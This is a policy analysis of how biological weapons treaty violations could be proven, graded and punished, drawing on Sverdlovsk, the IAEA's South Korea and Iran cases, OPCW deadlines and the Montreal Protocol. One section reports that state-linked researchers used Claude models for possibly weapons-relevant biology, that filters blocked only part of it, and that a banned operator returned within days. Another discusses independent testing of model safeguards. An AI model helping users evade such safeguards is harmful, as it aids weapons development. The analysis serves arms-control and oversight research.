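Under the UN Secretary-General's mechanism, any UN member can report a suspected use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons, and the Secretary-General can send experts without a Security Council vote. The General Assembly asked for this mechanism in 1987, during the Iran-Iraq war, and endorsed its working procedures in 1990. The UN has no standing team, so governments nominate experts and laboratories in advance. UN teams went to Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and to Syria in 2013, each time to investigate suspected use of chemical weapons. Nobody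 has yet used the mechanism for a biological case.

The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism covers only the use of weapons, so it cannot investigate a secret programme until somebody attacks. A team needs the host government's consent to enter, and its mandate may not include identifying the attacker, as was the case in Syria. *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Russia, China and sixteen other states asked the Secretary-General to review the rules in October 2026. Their complaint that the core procedures date from 1990 is accurate, although experts updated the technical appendices in 2007. A review could modernise the procedures further, but it could also give states a way to block investigations, which would remove the mechanism's main advantage over the Security Council.

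### Sverdlovsk and the hidden Soviet programme

In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory and asked the Soviet government for an explanation in March 1980. Soviet officials replied within days that people had eaten meat from infected animals. This explanation was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock there, and some respected American scientists believed it. The United States never took the case to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

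Bad meat would mainly have caused gut infections, in people living wherever it was sold, while airborne spores would have caused lung infections in people downwind. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from the KGB, and these showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax. In 1992 and 1993 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the meat story credible, took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the military compound. Livestock had died in villages further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April 1979, shortly before the first people fell ill.

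In 1994, fifteen years after the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, Meselson and his colleagues showed in *Science* where the spores had come from. This did not prove that the site was working on weapons, because a laboratory that tests vaccines may also expose animals to airborne anthrax. Insiders supplied the evidence of purpose. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed biological weapons on a huge scale. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992.

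British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw aerosol test chambers and production capacity that vaccine work could not easily explain. Their hosts denied having a weapons programme. A year later President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed and banned it. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on the trilateral process, under which mutual visits would start with civilian sites and extend to military ones. The civilian visits took place in 1993 and 1994, but the three governments could not agree on rules for the military sites, and the process had lapsed by about 1996. Foreign inspectors never reached the main Russian military biological institutes, including the one in Sverdlovsk.

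Russia suffered no formal penalty. The United States paid many former weapons scientists to do civilian research, which probably did more good than a penalty would have. But the visits did not establish whether the whole programme had ended, and American governments have since said repeatedly that they doubt it.

### Cuba's crop pest and Russia's complaint about Ukraine

On 21 October 1996 the crew of a Cuban airliner saw an American government aircraft release a mist over the province of Matanzas. Two months later Cuban officials found *Thrips palmi* there, an insect that damages potatoes and other crops. Cuba accused the United States of dropping it. The United States replied that the aircraft was on its way to anti-drug work in Colombia and that the pilot had used a smoke generator so that the airliner's crew could see him.

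Cuba's charge was within the BWC's scope, since the convention protects crops and animals as well as people. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that measures to strengthen the convention should also cover agriculture. In August 1997 Cuba obtained the first formal consultative meeting under Article V. It presented the crew's account and a timeline of the infestation but had no sample of what the aircraft had released. Twelve states sent written comments, and most saw no link between the flight and the insects, which were already spreading in the Caribbean. The case ended in December, when the British chairman, Ian Soutar, reported that the technical complexity and the passage of time had made a definitive conclusion impossible.

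Russia used the same procedure in 2022 to claim that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. It cited documents on US Defense Department funding, lists of pathogens held in the laboratories, an American patent for a drone that could release mosquitoes, and a Ukrainian company's enquiry about drones with spraying equipment. The United States and Ukraine answered that the money paid for disease surveillance and for securing collections left over from Soviet times. A formal meeting in September ended without consensus on any conclusion.

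Russia then turned to Article VI. Its draft resolution would have created a commission of all fifteen Security Council members to investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and ten members abstained. The resolution was seven votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, had told the Council that the UN knew of no such weapons programme but had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

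The Russian evidence was weak, because public health laboratories also hold pathogens and a patent does not show that anyone built the device. Yet the outcome was also unsatisfactory for Ukraine, which could answer questions for a week, but the convention has no neutral body that could have inspected its laboratories and cleared it of the accusation. Soviet officials had taken advantage of the same gap after Sverdlovsk to protect a false denial.

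### The verification protocol that failed in 2001

The BWC's members once came fairly close to creating such a body. The BWC Special Conference (1994) found general support for a new negotiating group, although its members recalled unsolved technical questions about which agents, types and quantities would matter. Three years later, the draft text from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) still had square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording, around the word "verification". In 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, presented a compromise of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities and accept visits to them. A new organisation could have investigated suspected violations, including at undeclared sites.

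The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence secrets and confidential business information. These objections could both be true, since a routine visit to a vaccine plant might reveal how the company makes its product but nothing about a secret site elsewhere. Supporters answered that declarations would at least give investigators something to check, and that cheats would have to worry about visits at short notice. The American drug industry disliked inspections, partly because of its experience with return visits by Russian teams under the trilateral process.

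Other countries' demands were also an obstacle. Several developing countries wanted relief from export controls in return for accepting inspections, and Russia wanted lists of agents and threshold quantities, which critics feared would narrow the ban. Because the talks required consensus, the American refusal ended them before it was clear whether the other disputes could be settled. Fluegel describes the discussion of verification as largely stagnant since then.

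### The BWC Working Group in 2026

The current BWC Working Group is negotiating the terms on which a later group would discuss verification. The *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces its mandate, which requires consensus and urged the group to finish by the end of 2025, a date it missed.

In February 2026 the delegates agreed that the Tenth Review Conference should create an "open-ended" group on compliance and verification, which any party could join, but they disagreed over what it should cover. According to *The BWC Working Group* (2026) by CBW Events, a service that reports daily on the meetings, the United States wanted to limit it to Article I and to Article II, on destroying existing stocks, while many others wanted a wider scope. The American limit would affect the four model obligations by leaving out Article IV, the source of the duty of prevention behind DNA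 screening.

Delegates also disagreed about the words "possible legally-binding measures". Some insisted that no voluntary system could verify anything, and others saw a role for voluntary measures alongside binding ones. Delegates had provisionally agreed on about 70% of the whole draft by the third day, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) puts the figure at 93.5% by the end of the August session, including text that delegates had approved only informally.

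On 21 August the full meeting accepted a Dutch compromise on the new group's subjects. An automatic United Nations transcript shows that the text follows Article I, with separate points on prohibited activities, agents and toxins (including their quantities), and equipment and means of delivery. The American delegation had raised questions about the term "legally-binding" earlier that week, and that issue remained difficult.

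The percentages overstate how secure the result is, because all agreement is provisional and any party can still reject the complete report. The final session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference that created the group, warned in August that failure would send the parties "back to square one". If they succeed, talks on verification can begin after the 2027 conference, but a binding result is not guaranteed.

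### What AI could contribute to verification

The US has proposed AI-based verification but has not yet described a system. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) recounts a lunchtime event in Geneva in December 2025 at which Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, listed possible uses for AI. It could help governments complete their annual declarations, flag potentially problematic research, monitor supply chains, improve DNA screening and support investigations. He mentioned verification only at the end, without connecting it to AI. The US submitted no working paper.

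Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes a more concrete version. Software would look for changes in declarations, scientific papers, patents, budgets and procurement notices in many languages. It might flag a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing, or an institute that buys far more high-containment equipment than before. A human analyst would review the flag, and a government could then ask a question under Article V. The article proposes a voluntary one-year pilot, with written reasons for each flag and time for the state to reply.

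Software that flags a laboratory because it has stopped publishing can help governments decide where to look, but it cannot determine why the laboratory stopped without evidence from inside. The laboratory's grant may have run out, it may be seeking a patent, or it may have moved to secret work, which might itself be defensive. Developers would also have few confirmed secret programmes on which to train or test the software, so nobody could state its error rate with much confidence. And since violators are rare, even a fairly accurate system would flag mostly innocent states.

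The available data are also lopsided. Of 113 states that submitted declarations, 74 restricted access to them, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. Other parties to the convention can read restricted declarations, so a system run by the parties could use them with members' permission, but a system built on public data could not. CBW Events (2025) reported a record 117 submissions by December 2025, but about seventy parties had still filed nothing. Open countries would attract more flags simply because they publish more. A state that wanted to avoid attention could publish less, or plant misleading documents for the software to find.

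### Evidence that someone is developing a weapon

AI companies may hold better evidence than public documents provide. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which researchers, several with links to state institutions, had used Claude models for work that could support biological weapons. The first case came to light in May, when an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. It presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military research institute.

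The other cases involved bird flu, the virus family that includes smallpox, animal venoms, and bacterial and viral proteins. Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, for *The New York Times*, that the company had disrupted potential plots, but it blocked only part of the activity. The filters limited the bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which still gave some help, and most requests in the last three cases went through. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator behind the first case returned within days.

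These logs are good evidence of what someone asked but poor evidence of what happened in a laboratory. In the first case, they showed a mismatch between the stated researchers and the site. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and it withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders cannot test its account. It also has a commercial interest in how the public sees its safeguards. A 30-day search of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Drew Endy, a Stanford biologist, called the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, according to the Greek outlet Enikos's summary of another *New York Times* article.

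A scientist's sincere denial would not settle whether a violation took place. Anthropic points out that most Biopreparat researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work, because their superiors had not told them the program's purpose. The BWC's general purpose criterion, which judges work by its purpose, is therefore hard to apply from outside. A defender testing a vaccine may, like an attacker, grow the pathogen, study how it evades immunity and keep the results secret.

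Much of the available evidence is weak even when it is accurate, because defensive laboratories do many of the same things as weapons laboratories. As an invented example, suppose observers think there is a 10% chance that a laboratory serves a weapons programme, and then learn that it works in secret. If 90% of weapons laboratories and 60% of defensive ones work in secret, the chance rises only to about 14%. If the observers instead find bomblets designed to spread a pathogen, which 30% of weapons laboratories have but only 0.1% of defensive ones, the chance rises to about 97%. Even bomblets are not conclusive, though. In the late 1990s the CIA built and tested a replica of a Soviet bomblet, saying that it needed to understand the threat, and American officials disagreed about whether the BWC allowed this.

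The model ban on AI-aided weapons work requires evidence of purpose from several sources. Provider logs could show what an institute tried to design. Purchase records could show whether it was producing more than its stated work needed. UN inspectors in Iraq used this method in 1995, when they found that the country had imported tonnes of bacterial growth medium that its hospitals could not have used. Iraq then admitted that it had produced biological agents. Inspectors could also look for filling and dispersal equipment, and insiders could explain the orders they received. If the institute ran a downloaded model on its own computers, there would be no provider logs, and inspectors would have to rely on the other evidence.

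Intelligence agencies often have the earliest evidence but cannot show it to everyone. The Washington Times (2025) reported that American agencies suspect China of using research on seafood poisoning as cover for weapons work with marine toxins. The same experiments could protect people who eat shellfish. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence community's 2026 judgment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes. Other governments may have good reasons to believe these assessments but cannot check them without the underlying evidence.

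### Evidence for the other three obligations

Compliance with mandatory synthesis screening is easier to establish. A treaty body could read the national law, ask how many suppliers the regulator had inspected, and examine a sample of the suppliers' order records under confidentiality rules. A regulator could also place authorised test orders and see whether the supplier checked them. One missed order would show that a check had failed, but to establish a violation by the state, investigators would need to show that it had no adequate law or had tolerated repeated failures. New designs will cause honest disagreements, because a supplier may be unable to tell what a sequence does if it resembles nothing on the lists of dangerous organisms.

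When a rule requires tested safeguards on AI models, the best proof of a violation is an evaluation by a laboratory independent of the developer. The laboratory should test the exact version that the public will use and keep the outputs so that a second laboratory can repeat the work. If a tester gets forbidden help from the model, the safeguard failed in that test, but an unsuccessful attempt shows less because another tester might have tried harder. Anthropic writes that its tests clearly placed its 2025 models well below the level at which they could help experts with dangerous research, but that the evidence for current models is uncertain. If a treaty banned dangerous models, two competent laboratories could disagree for months about whether a model was dangerous. A treaty would do better to require that the model be tested, the results submitted and any failure repaired, each by a fixed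 date.

If a state misses the deadline for filing a declaration, the missed deadline is itself evidence of a violation. A false declaration is harder to prove, and investigators would compare it with publications, purchases, satellite images and, where the treaty allowed it, what they found on a visit. If a state failed to report an incident, they would have to establish what officials knew and when. A local hospital may mistake a laboratory infection for a natural illness, in which case the ministry may not know there is anything to report. Ignorance is a much less likely explanation if officials seize the hospital's records, as the KGB did in Sverdlovsk.

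### Standards of proof that rise with the response

A standard of proof is the degree of certainty that decision-makers must reach before they act. Let p be the probability that the state committed the violation, B the benefit of acting against a guilty state and C the harm of acting against an innocent one. Acting is worthwhile if p × B exceeds (1 − p) × C, which means that

p > C / (B + C)

A request for clarification might do 1 unit of harm if the state is innocent and 19 units of good if it is guilty, so a 5% suspicion is enough to send it. If trade sanctions would do 60 units of harm to an innocent state and 20 units of good against a guilty one, the parties should be more than 75% sure of guilt before imposing them. Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, but the calculation shows why it would be a mistake to use a single standard of proof for every response.

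International courts already require stronger proof for graver charges. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. The following illustrative scale, which no treaty contains, applies the same idea to the model obligations.

| Response | Required certainty | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
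| Request for clarification | A specific reason to ask | One credible source, or an automated flag that an analyst has checked |
| Formal consultation or a visit | Reasonable suspicion | Two independent sources, and a reply that leaves the question open |
| Loss of votes, supplies or other membership benefits | More likely than not | Records or tests that other parties can examine, after the state has had time to answer |
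| Economic sanctions | Clear and convincing | An independent investigation that has tested innocent explanations and attributed the act to the state |
| Force | Fully conclusive | Physical evidence and evidence of purpose, open to checking by other governments, in addition to the separate legal conditions for using force |

The required certainty must be about the particular violation being penalised. A treaty body can be completely sure that a state failed to file a declaration and still have no idea whether it has a weapons programme. That would justify a penalty for the missing declaration, but not sanctions for a weapons programme.

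A guilty state could exploit high standards of proof by keeping investigators out. In its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, the International Court of Justice allowed a wider use of circumstantial evidence when the accused state controls the territory where the direct evidence would be. A Biological Weapons Convention body could do the same. If the treaty required access, the body could also treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a violation in itself and withdraw membership benefits. It should be more cautious about inferring from the refusal that the state has a weapon. Iraq was evasive with inspectors for years, and the United States went to war in 2003 partly over mobile biological weapons laboratories that turned out not to exist. The main source for the claim was one Iraqi informant, whom American intelligence officers had not been able to question themselves.

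## Grading violations and correcting the minor ones

Once they have proof that a state broke a rule, the other parties have to grade the violation before deciding how harshly to respond. Arms control treaties provide little help with this, so the best guide is how governments have graded real cases.

### What makes one violation worse than another

Revill and colleagues place violations on a spectrum from technical lapses to deliberate breaches of a treaty's core purpose. Where a case falls depends first on the harm or risk it created. In biology, risk usually matters more, because responding only after an outbreak is too late. The same software fault is much more serious if it lets through an order for part of a dangerous virus than if it lets through one for a harmless gene, even if nobody falls ill.

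Intent separates a government that chose to break a rule from one that failed to keep it. Officials seldom admit that they broke a rule on purpose, so investigators often infer intent from concealment. But officials can also obstruct an inspection for innocent reasons. *Proliferation Alert!* (Findlay 2015) recounts a nuclear inspection that Egyptian officials tried to delay. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then headed the IAEA, heard that they were embarrassed by the state of the site and wanted to clean it first.

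Duration and repetition also affect how serious a violation is. A week-long lapse may be an accident, but one that lasts five years shows at least that nobody was checking. A repeated lapse is more worrying if the state has received help with compliance since the first one.

A state's cooperation after a violation is discovered is better evidence of what it will do next than of how serious the violation was, so it should soften the response without changing the violation's grade. States that report themselves deserve the largest reduction. If others have a 30% chance of discovering a violation and the penalty is 20, the expected penalty for staying silent is 6, so a calculating state will confess only if the penalty for confessing is lower than that. The state must also give up whatever it gained, or it could profit by breaking the rule and then confessing.

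Grading a case by its risk and then adjusting the grade up or down for the other criteria is simpler than adding up points for each criterion, which would give a false impression of precision. Proof that a state intended to make a weapon should put the case in the highest grade, however little the state had produced.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

The IAEA has graded nuclear violations for decades without a precise definition of non-compliance. According to Findlay, its member states have been reluctant to supply one. The agency's glossary gives only examples. As listed in UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), these are not ranked by severity and include diverting nuclear material, breaking the reporting rules and interfering with IAEA equipment.

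The agency does have a measure of quantity, the "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material for a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. If a mismatch in the records involves a significant quantity, inspectors treat it as a possible anomaly and tell the Director General. Even then, the state first gets a chance to explain.

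The legal texts leave room for argument about what happens next. The IAEA's statute requires its Board of Governors, which represents 35 governments, to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council. But under the standard inspection agreement, the Board "may" report when the agency cannot verify that material has stayed in peaceful use. UNIDIR concludes that in practice the Board decides for itself whether to report.

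In August 2004 South Korea told the agency that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000 without declaring it. They had made about 200 milligrams, less than a hundred-thousandth of a significant quantity. But the agency reported enrichment as high as 77%, far above the level that power reactors need.

Inspectors visited in August, September and November, and more admissions followed. In the early 1980s scientists had irradiated 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium in a Seoul research reactor and studied how to separate plutonium from it. They had also converted uranium into other chemical forms and tested a chemical method of enrichment. The government said it had not known of or authorised the experiments.

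In November the Board's chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada, said the failure to report this work was "of serious concern". She added that the quantities had not been significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued. The Board passed no resolution and did not report the case to the Security Council. South Korea dismissed staff and created a new oversight body. The agency concluded that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use in 2007.

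Pierre Goldschmidt, then the agency's head of safeguards, thought the Board had set an unfortunate precedent, partly for political reasons. Findlay reports his evidence that in 1999 South Korea refused to acknowledge the plutonium work, that in 2002 and 2003 it refused requests to visit its laser centre, and that its first disclosure, in August 2004, was incomplete. South Korea lobbied Washington to avoid comparison with North Korea and Iran, and the US ambassador told the Board that the violation was not worth reporting.

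Keeping the case away from the Security Council was defensible, since the work had stopped and the state was cooperating. Avoiding the word "non-compliance" was harder to defend, because the Board had used it for Libya only eight months earlier. Libya's violations were far more serious, since it had pursued enrichment for more than a decade and obtained weapon designs, but it had then disclosed the programme and agreed to give it up. The Board correctly declared that Libya's past failures constituted non-compliance, but it responded mildly, praising Libya's cooperation and reporting the case to the Council "for information purposes only".

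### Chemical weapons destroyed years late

The OPCW faced a violation that nobody could dispute, because the convention set a deadline. States that owned chemical weapons had to destroy them by 29 April 2007, and members could extend this by at most five years. The United States had declared about 28,000 tonnes and Russia about 40,000. Both received the full extension and still missed the deadline, as did Libya, which had joined the convention in 2004. By April 2012 the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stockpile, Russia a little over 60% and Libya roughly half.

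Their reasons differed. Americans who lived near the storage sites opposed incinerators, and Congress ordered the army to find other ways to destroy some of the weapons. Russia was short of money and depended partly on foreign help to build its plants. In Libya, destruction stopped in 2011, the year of the civil war, and the new government then declared shells that the Gaddafi regime had hidden.

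The convention allowed no second extension. In December 2011 the OPCW's members voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, for an arrangement that left the 2012 deadline in place but did not declare any state in violation or impose a penalty. Each late state had to submit a plan with a completion date, report regularly on its progress and accept visits by representatives of the OPCW's Executive Council. The members would review progress every year.

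Russia finished destroying its chemical weapons in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, eleven years late. Libya destroyed its last mustard gas in early 2014 and shipped its remaining precursor chemicals to Germany in 2016. The arrangement therefore achieved the convention's aim with few drawbacks. It suited states that were destroying their weapons openly, under inspection, and apparently did not want to keep them. It is much less reassuring for a state that is stalling, because the plans specified no consequences for missing the new date too.

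### The Montreal Protocol's procedure

Environmental law has a better-developed procedure for correcting violations. In *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, Dunworth (2019) thinks arms controllers have neglected this field. The parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, adopted a provisional non-compliance procedure in 1990 and a lasting one in 1992.

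A case begins when a state reports that it cannot comply despite genuine efforts, when another party raises a concern, or when the treaty's secretariat notices a problem in the data that every party must submit. If the secretariat finds the problem, it asks the state to explain. If the answer does not resolve the matter, or none arrives within three months, the case goes to the Implementation Committee, which consists of ten parties from different regions.

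The committee cannot punish anyone. It invites the state to discuss what went wrong and works out an action plan, usually with yearly limits on the chemical in question. It then sends a recommendation to the annual meeting of all the parties, which decides.

The parties have agreed on a list of measures for these decisions. The mildest is assistance, which can include money, training and help with collecting data. The list also includes a caution, which is a formal warning. The most severe measure is suspending specific treaty rights, including rights to trade and funding. The parties often combine assistance with a caution. They approve the plan and warn that if the state misses its targets, exporting countries may stop supplying it with the chemical.

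An early test of the procedure came in May 1995, when Russia and four other formerly communist countries announced that they could not stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the deadline of 1 January 1996. The committee treated the announcement as a self-report. That December the parties backed international assistance for Russia but made it depend on Russia's dealings with the committee. They also limited Russian exports of CFCs largely to other former Soviet republics. The parties adopted the decision over Russia's objection.

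The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, then paid for Russian companies to change their equipment, and donor governments paid through the World Bank to close the factories. CFC production ended in December 2000, almost five years late. The money was probably the main reason it ended, but Russia had to keep talking to the committee to receive that money.

The Montreal Protocol's non-compliance procedure works less well when no country admits to a violation. In 2018, scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries had reported almost no production. Later measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers and emissions fell, but the parties never formally found China in non-compliance. No instrument could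 detect that a country's DNA suppliers had stopped checking their customers, so a biological treaty would need audits and test orders.

The regime would also need a rule about states that refuse help. Dunworth notes that treaties often encourage assistance without obliging anyone to offer or accept it. A state should remain free to decline assistance, but one that turns down lawyers, training and money can no longer cite a lack of them as the reason it failed to comply.

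### Size, powerful friends or cooperation

In 2022, Robert Hughes, a specialist in nuclear arms control at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, compared responses to violations of the biological, chemical and nuclear treaties. In the cases he studied, small violations led to consultation and cooperation, whatever the treaty prescribed, while large ones led to the prescribed measures. He also found that the permanent members of the Security Council and their allies were essentially immune to punishment.

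The finding is plausible but rests on only about half a dozen cases, roughly two for each treaty, so it is hard to tell whether the response depended on the size of the violation or on who committed it. South Korea's experiments were small, but South Korea is also an American ally. Two of the three states that missed the chemical weapons deadline, Russia and the United States, were permanent members of the UN Security Council. Libya, the third, received the same treatment, but the OPCW could hardly have punished Libya for a delay it was excusing in the other two.

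Cooperation may explain as much as either factor. By 2020, according to UNIDIR, the Director General had brought eight nuclear cases to the Board. The Board reported Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria to the Security Council for action. All four had obstructed inspectors or left important questions unanswered. It reported Romania and Libya for information only, and did not report South Korea or Egypt. These four had helped resolve their cases, though some inspectors thought Egypt did so grudgingly. Libya fits Hughes's pattern poorly because it had committed a large violation and had few powerful friends, yet received a mild response.

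Eight cases are also too few to settle the question. A state with powerful friends may find it easier to cooperate because it has less reason to fear how others will respond if it admits a violation.

### Four grades for the model obligations

The table applies the criteria to the four model obligations. Like the obligations themselves, the grades are illustrative.

| Grade | AI-aided weapons work | Synthesis screening | Safeguards on AI models | Declarations and incident reports | Usual first response |
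|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical lapse | The criminal law bans weapons work but does not clearly cover design by computer | A supplier misses a low-risk order because its software is out of date | A regulator sends in complete test results a few weeks late | A ministry files its declaration late | Clarification, technical help and a date for correction |
| 2. Serious neglect | A ministry funds risky military research without reviewing its purpose | The state still has no screening law long after the deadline | A regulator allows the release of an untested model | The state overlooks a major laboratory in its declaration | A published correction plan and an immediate halt to the dangerous activity |
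| 3. Deliberate evasion | Officials block an inquiry into a military institute's designs | The state exempts a favoured supplier and hides its records | Officials approve test results that they know to be false | Officials conceal a serious laboratory accident | Loss of membership benefits and closer inspection |
| 4. Support for a weapon | The state uses AI to develop a biological weapon | The state tells a supplier to skip checks for a weapons programme | The state strips a model's safeguards for use in that programme | The state hides a weapons facility | Referral to a higher body, usually the UN Security Council |

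A case can move between grades as facts emerge. If outdated software lets through part of a dangerous virus, the risk raises the violation from grade 1 to grade 2. If the regulator then alters the supplier's records, the violation becomes grade 3. On a similar nuclear scale, South Korea's experiments would probably start at grade 2, and its earlier refusals and denials would raise them to grade 3. Its later cooperation would justify the milder response the Board chose, but the grade would stay on record in case of another violation.

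The line between neglect and evasion will cause the most disputes, because penalties begin there and it depends on intent. Precise definitions might not help much. Findlay argues that any definition of non-compliance will run into difficulty in ambiguous cases, and that the agency and its Board need flexibility. He has a point, but flexibility also makes it easier to favour allies. Publishing the criteria and giving written reasons for each grade would leave room for judgement while forcing governments to explain why they treated similar cases differently.

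### Whether leniency invites more violations

Lenient treatment of small violations may encourage states to test what they can get away with. A government that faces no consequences for its first violation might try another, and keep each one too small to provoke a strong reaction. Revill and colleagues warn that postponing difficult questions might encourage violations or let existing ones get worse.

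Some evidence suggests that one lenient decision makes the next one easier. Three months after the South Korean decision, the Board also declined to report Egypt, which had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material and facilities. Goldschmidt believed that the South Korean precedent influenced the outcome. This does not suggest that Egypt broke the rules because it expected leniency, since some of its undeclared work was up to forty years old.

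A correction plan with deadlines answers much of this objection. The plan should state what the government must do, by when, and what evidence it must provide. If the government misses a deadline, the other parties no longer have to argue about why it broke the original rule. The missed deadline is a new violation that is easy to prove, and the government has already had time and an offer of help. A caution like those issued under the Montreal Protocol can name the next measure in advance, so the parties don't have to start negotiating it after the deadline passes.

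Even the threat of a report to other governments can change how a state responds. A few years after Egypt's first case, its government sent ElBaradei a letter accusing his agency of incompetence or bad faith over the agency's public remarks about traces of highly enriched uranium. He told the Egyptian ambassador that unless Egypt withdrew the letter, he would give the Board a full account of the problems his inspectors had found. Egypt sent a conciliatory letter within days.

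Deadlines work badly when the violator wants to delay, as critics of the Board's slow referral of Iran feared. A correction plan should therefore stop the dangerous activity at once and allow time only for repairs. A state might have ninety days to file a missing declaration. But a supplier with a broken screening system should hold its risky orders until the system works, and a developer should not release a model until it has been tested. The parties should extend a deadline only if the state has completed the earlier steps.

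The regime should also count lapses across all four obligations together. A state that files one declaration late, leaves one supplier unchecked and loses one set of test results may have committed three technical lapses, or it may be testing how closely it is watched. Treating a third lapse within two years as serious neglect would make such testing riskier. The count should begin only after the state has been offered help, or the rule would mainly catch governments with too few officials.

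## Who decides to escalate: votes, vetoes and automatic triggers

A correction plan can name the next penalty in advance, but the regime still needs a way to impose it if the state misses its deadline. A treaty can require all the parties to agree, or only a large majority. It can also send the case to the UN Security Council, or let the penalty take effect automatically unless a vote stops it. This choice largely determines the chance that other states agree on a response (*a* in the deterrence condition), so it can matter more than the size of the penalty.

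### Consensus and the talks on autonomous weapons

Under consensus, a decision passes only if no party objects. The BWC's meetings work this way, as do those of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. In November 2026 its parties spent a week in Geneva discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human involvement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (2026) reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

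The conference ended on 21 November with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that this leaves open whether any future measures will be binding. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, complained that governments had agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year", according to an Associated Press report on WFTV (2026). The previous review conference ended in much the same way in December 2021. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported a Swiss complaint that some countries were misusing the consensus rule to block changes.

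The convention has 128 parties, so if all the supporters in 2026 belonged to it, they would have had the two-thirds majority that many other treaties require. But the opponents include leading developers of these weapons, and a treaty without them might change little. Campaigners in 2021 suggested that willing states go ahead alone, as they had with anti-personnel mines. The 1997 mine ban greatly reduced the use of mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

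Consensus works even worse for punishing a breach than for writing a rule, which was the aim of the Geneva talks. Excluding the accused state from the decision would not solve the problem. If each of the other 188 parties to the BWC had only a 1% chance of objecting to a penalty, independently of the rest, the chance that nobody objected would be about 15% (0.99^188).

### Majorities in treaty bodies

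No member of the OPCW has a veto. The full conference of members first tries to reach consensus on matters of substance. If it cannot, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours, and a two-thirds majority of those voting can then decide. In June 2018 members voted 82 to 24, over Russia's objections, to let the organisation's staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia had used its Security Council veto to end an earlier UN investigation, but to block the OPCW decision it would have needed more than a third of the votes.

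The IAEA's Board of Governors takes most decisions by a simple majority of those voting, so a government that wants to protect an ally has to win over other governments or persuade them to wait. Delay has often worked. The Board has no deadline for reporting non-compliance, and it can avoid having to report by not using the term "non-compliance", as it did with South Korea.

### Iran's first referral

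In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites, and inspectors established the following year that Iran had hidden nuclear work for about 18 years. The Board criticised Iran but did not find it in non-compliance, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating a suspension of uranium enrichment. Iran restarted part of the programme in August 2005. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, but did not set a date for any report to the Council. On 4 February 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran. Russia and China, which had abstained in September, voted in favour.

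In July 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. Iran refused, and in December the Council imposed its first sanctions, fifteen months after the Board's finding. Russia obtained an exemption for the Bushehr reactor, which a Russian company was building. Iran continued to refuse, and the Council imposed more sanctions in 2007, 2008 and 2010, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts.

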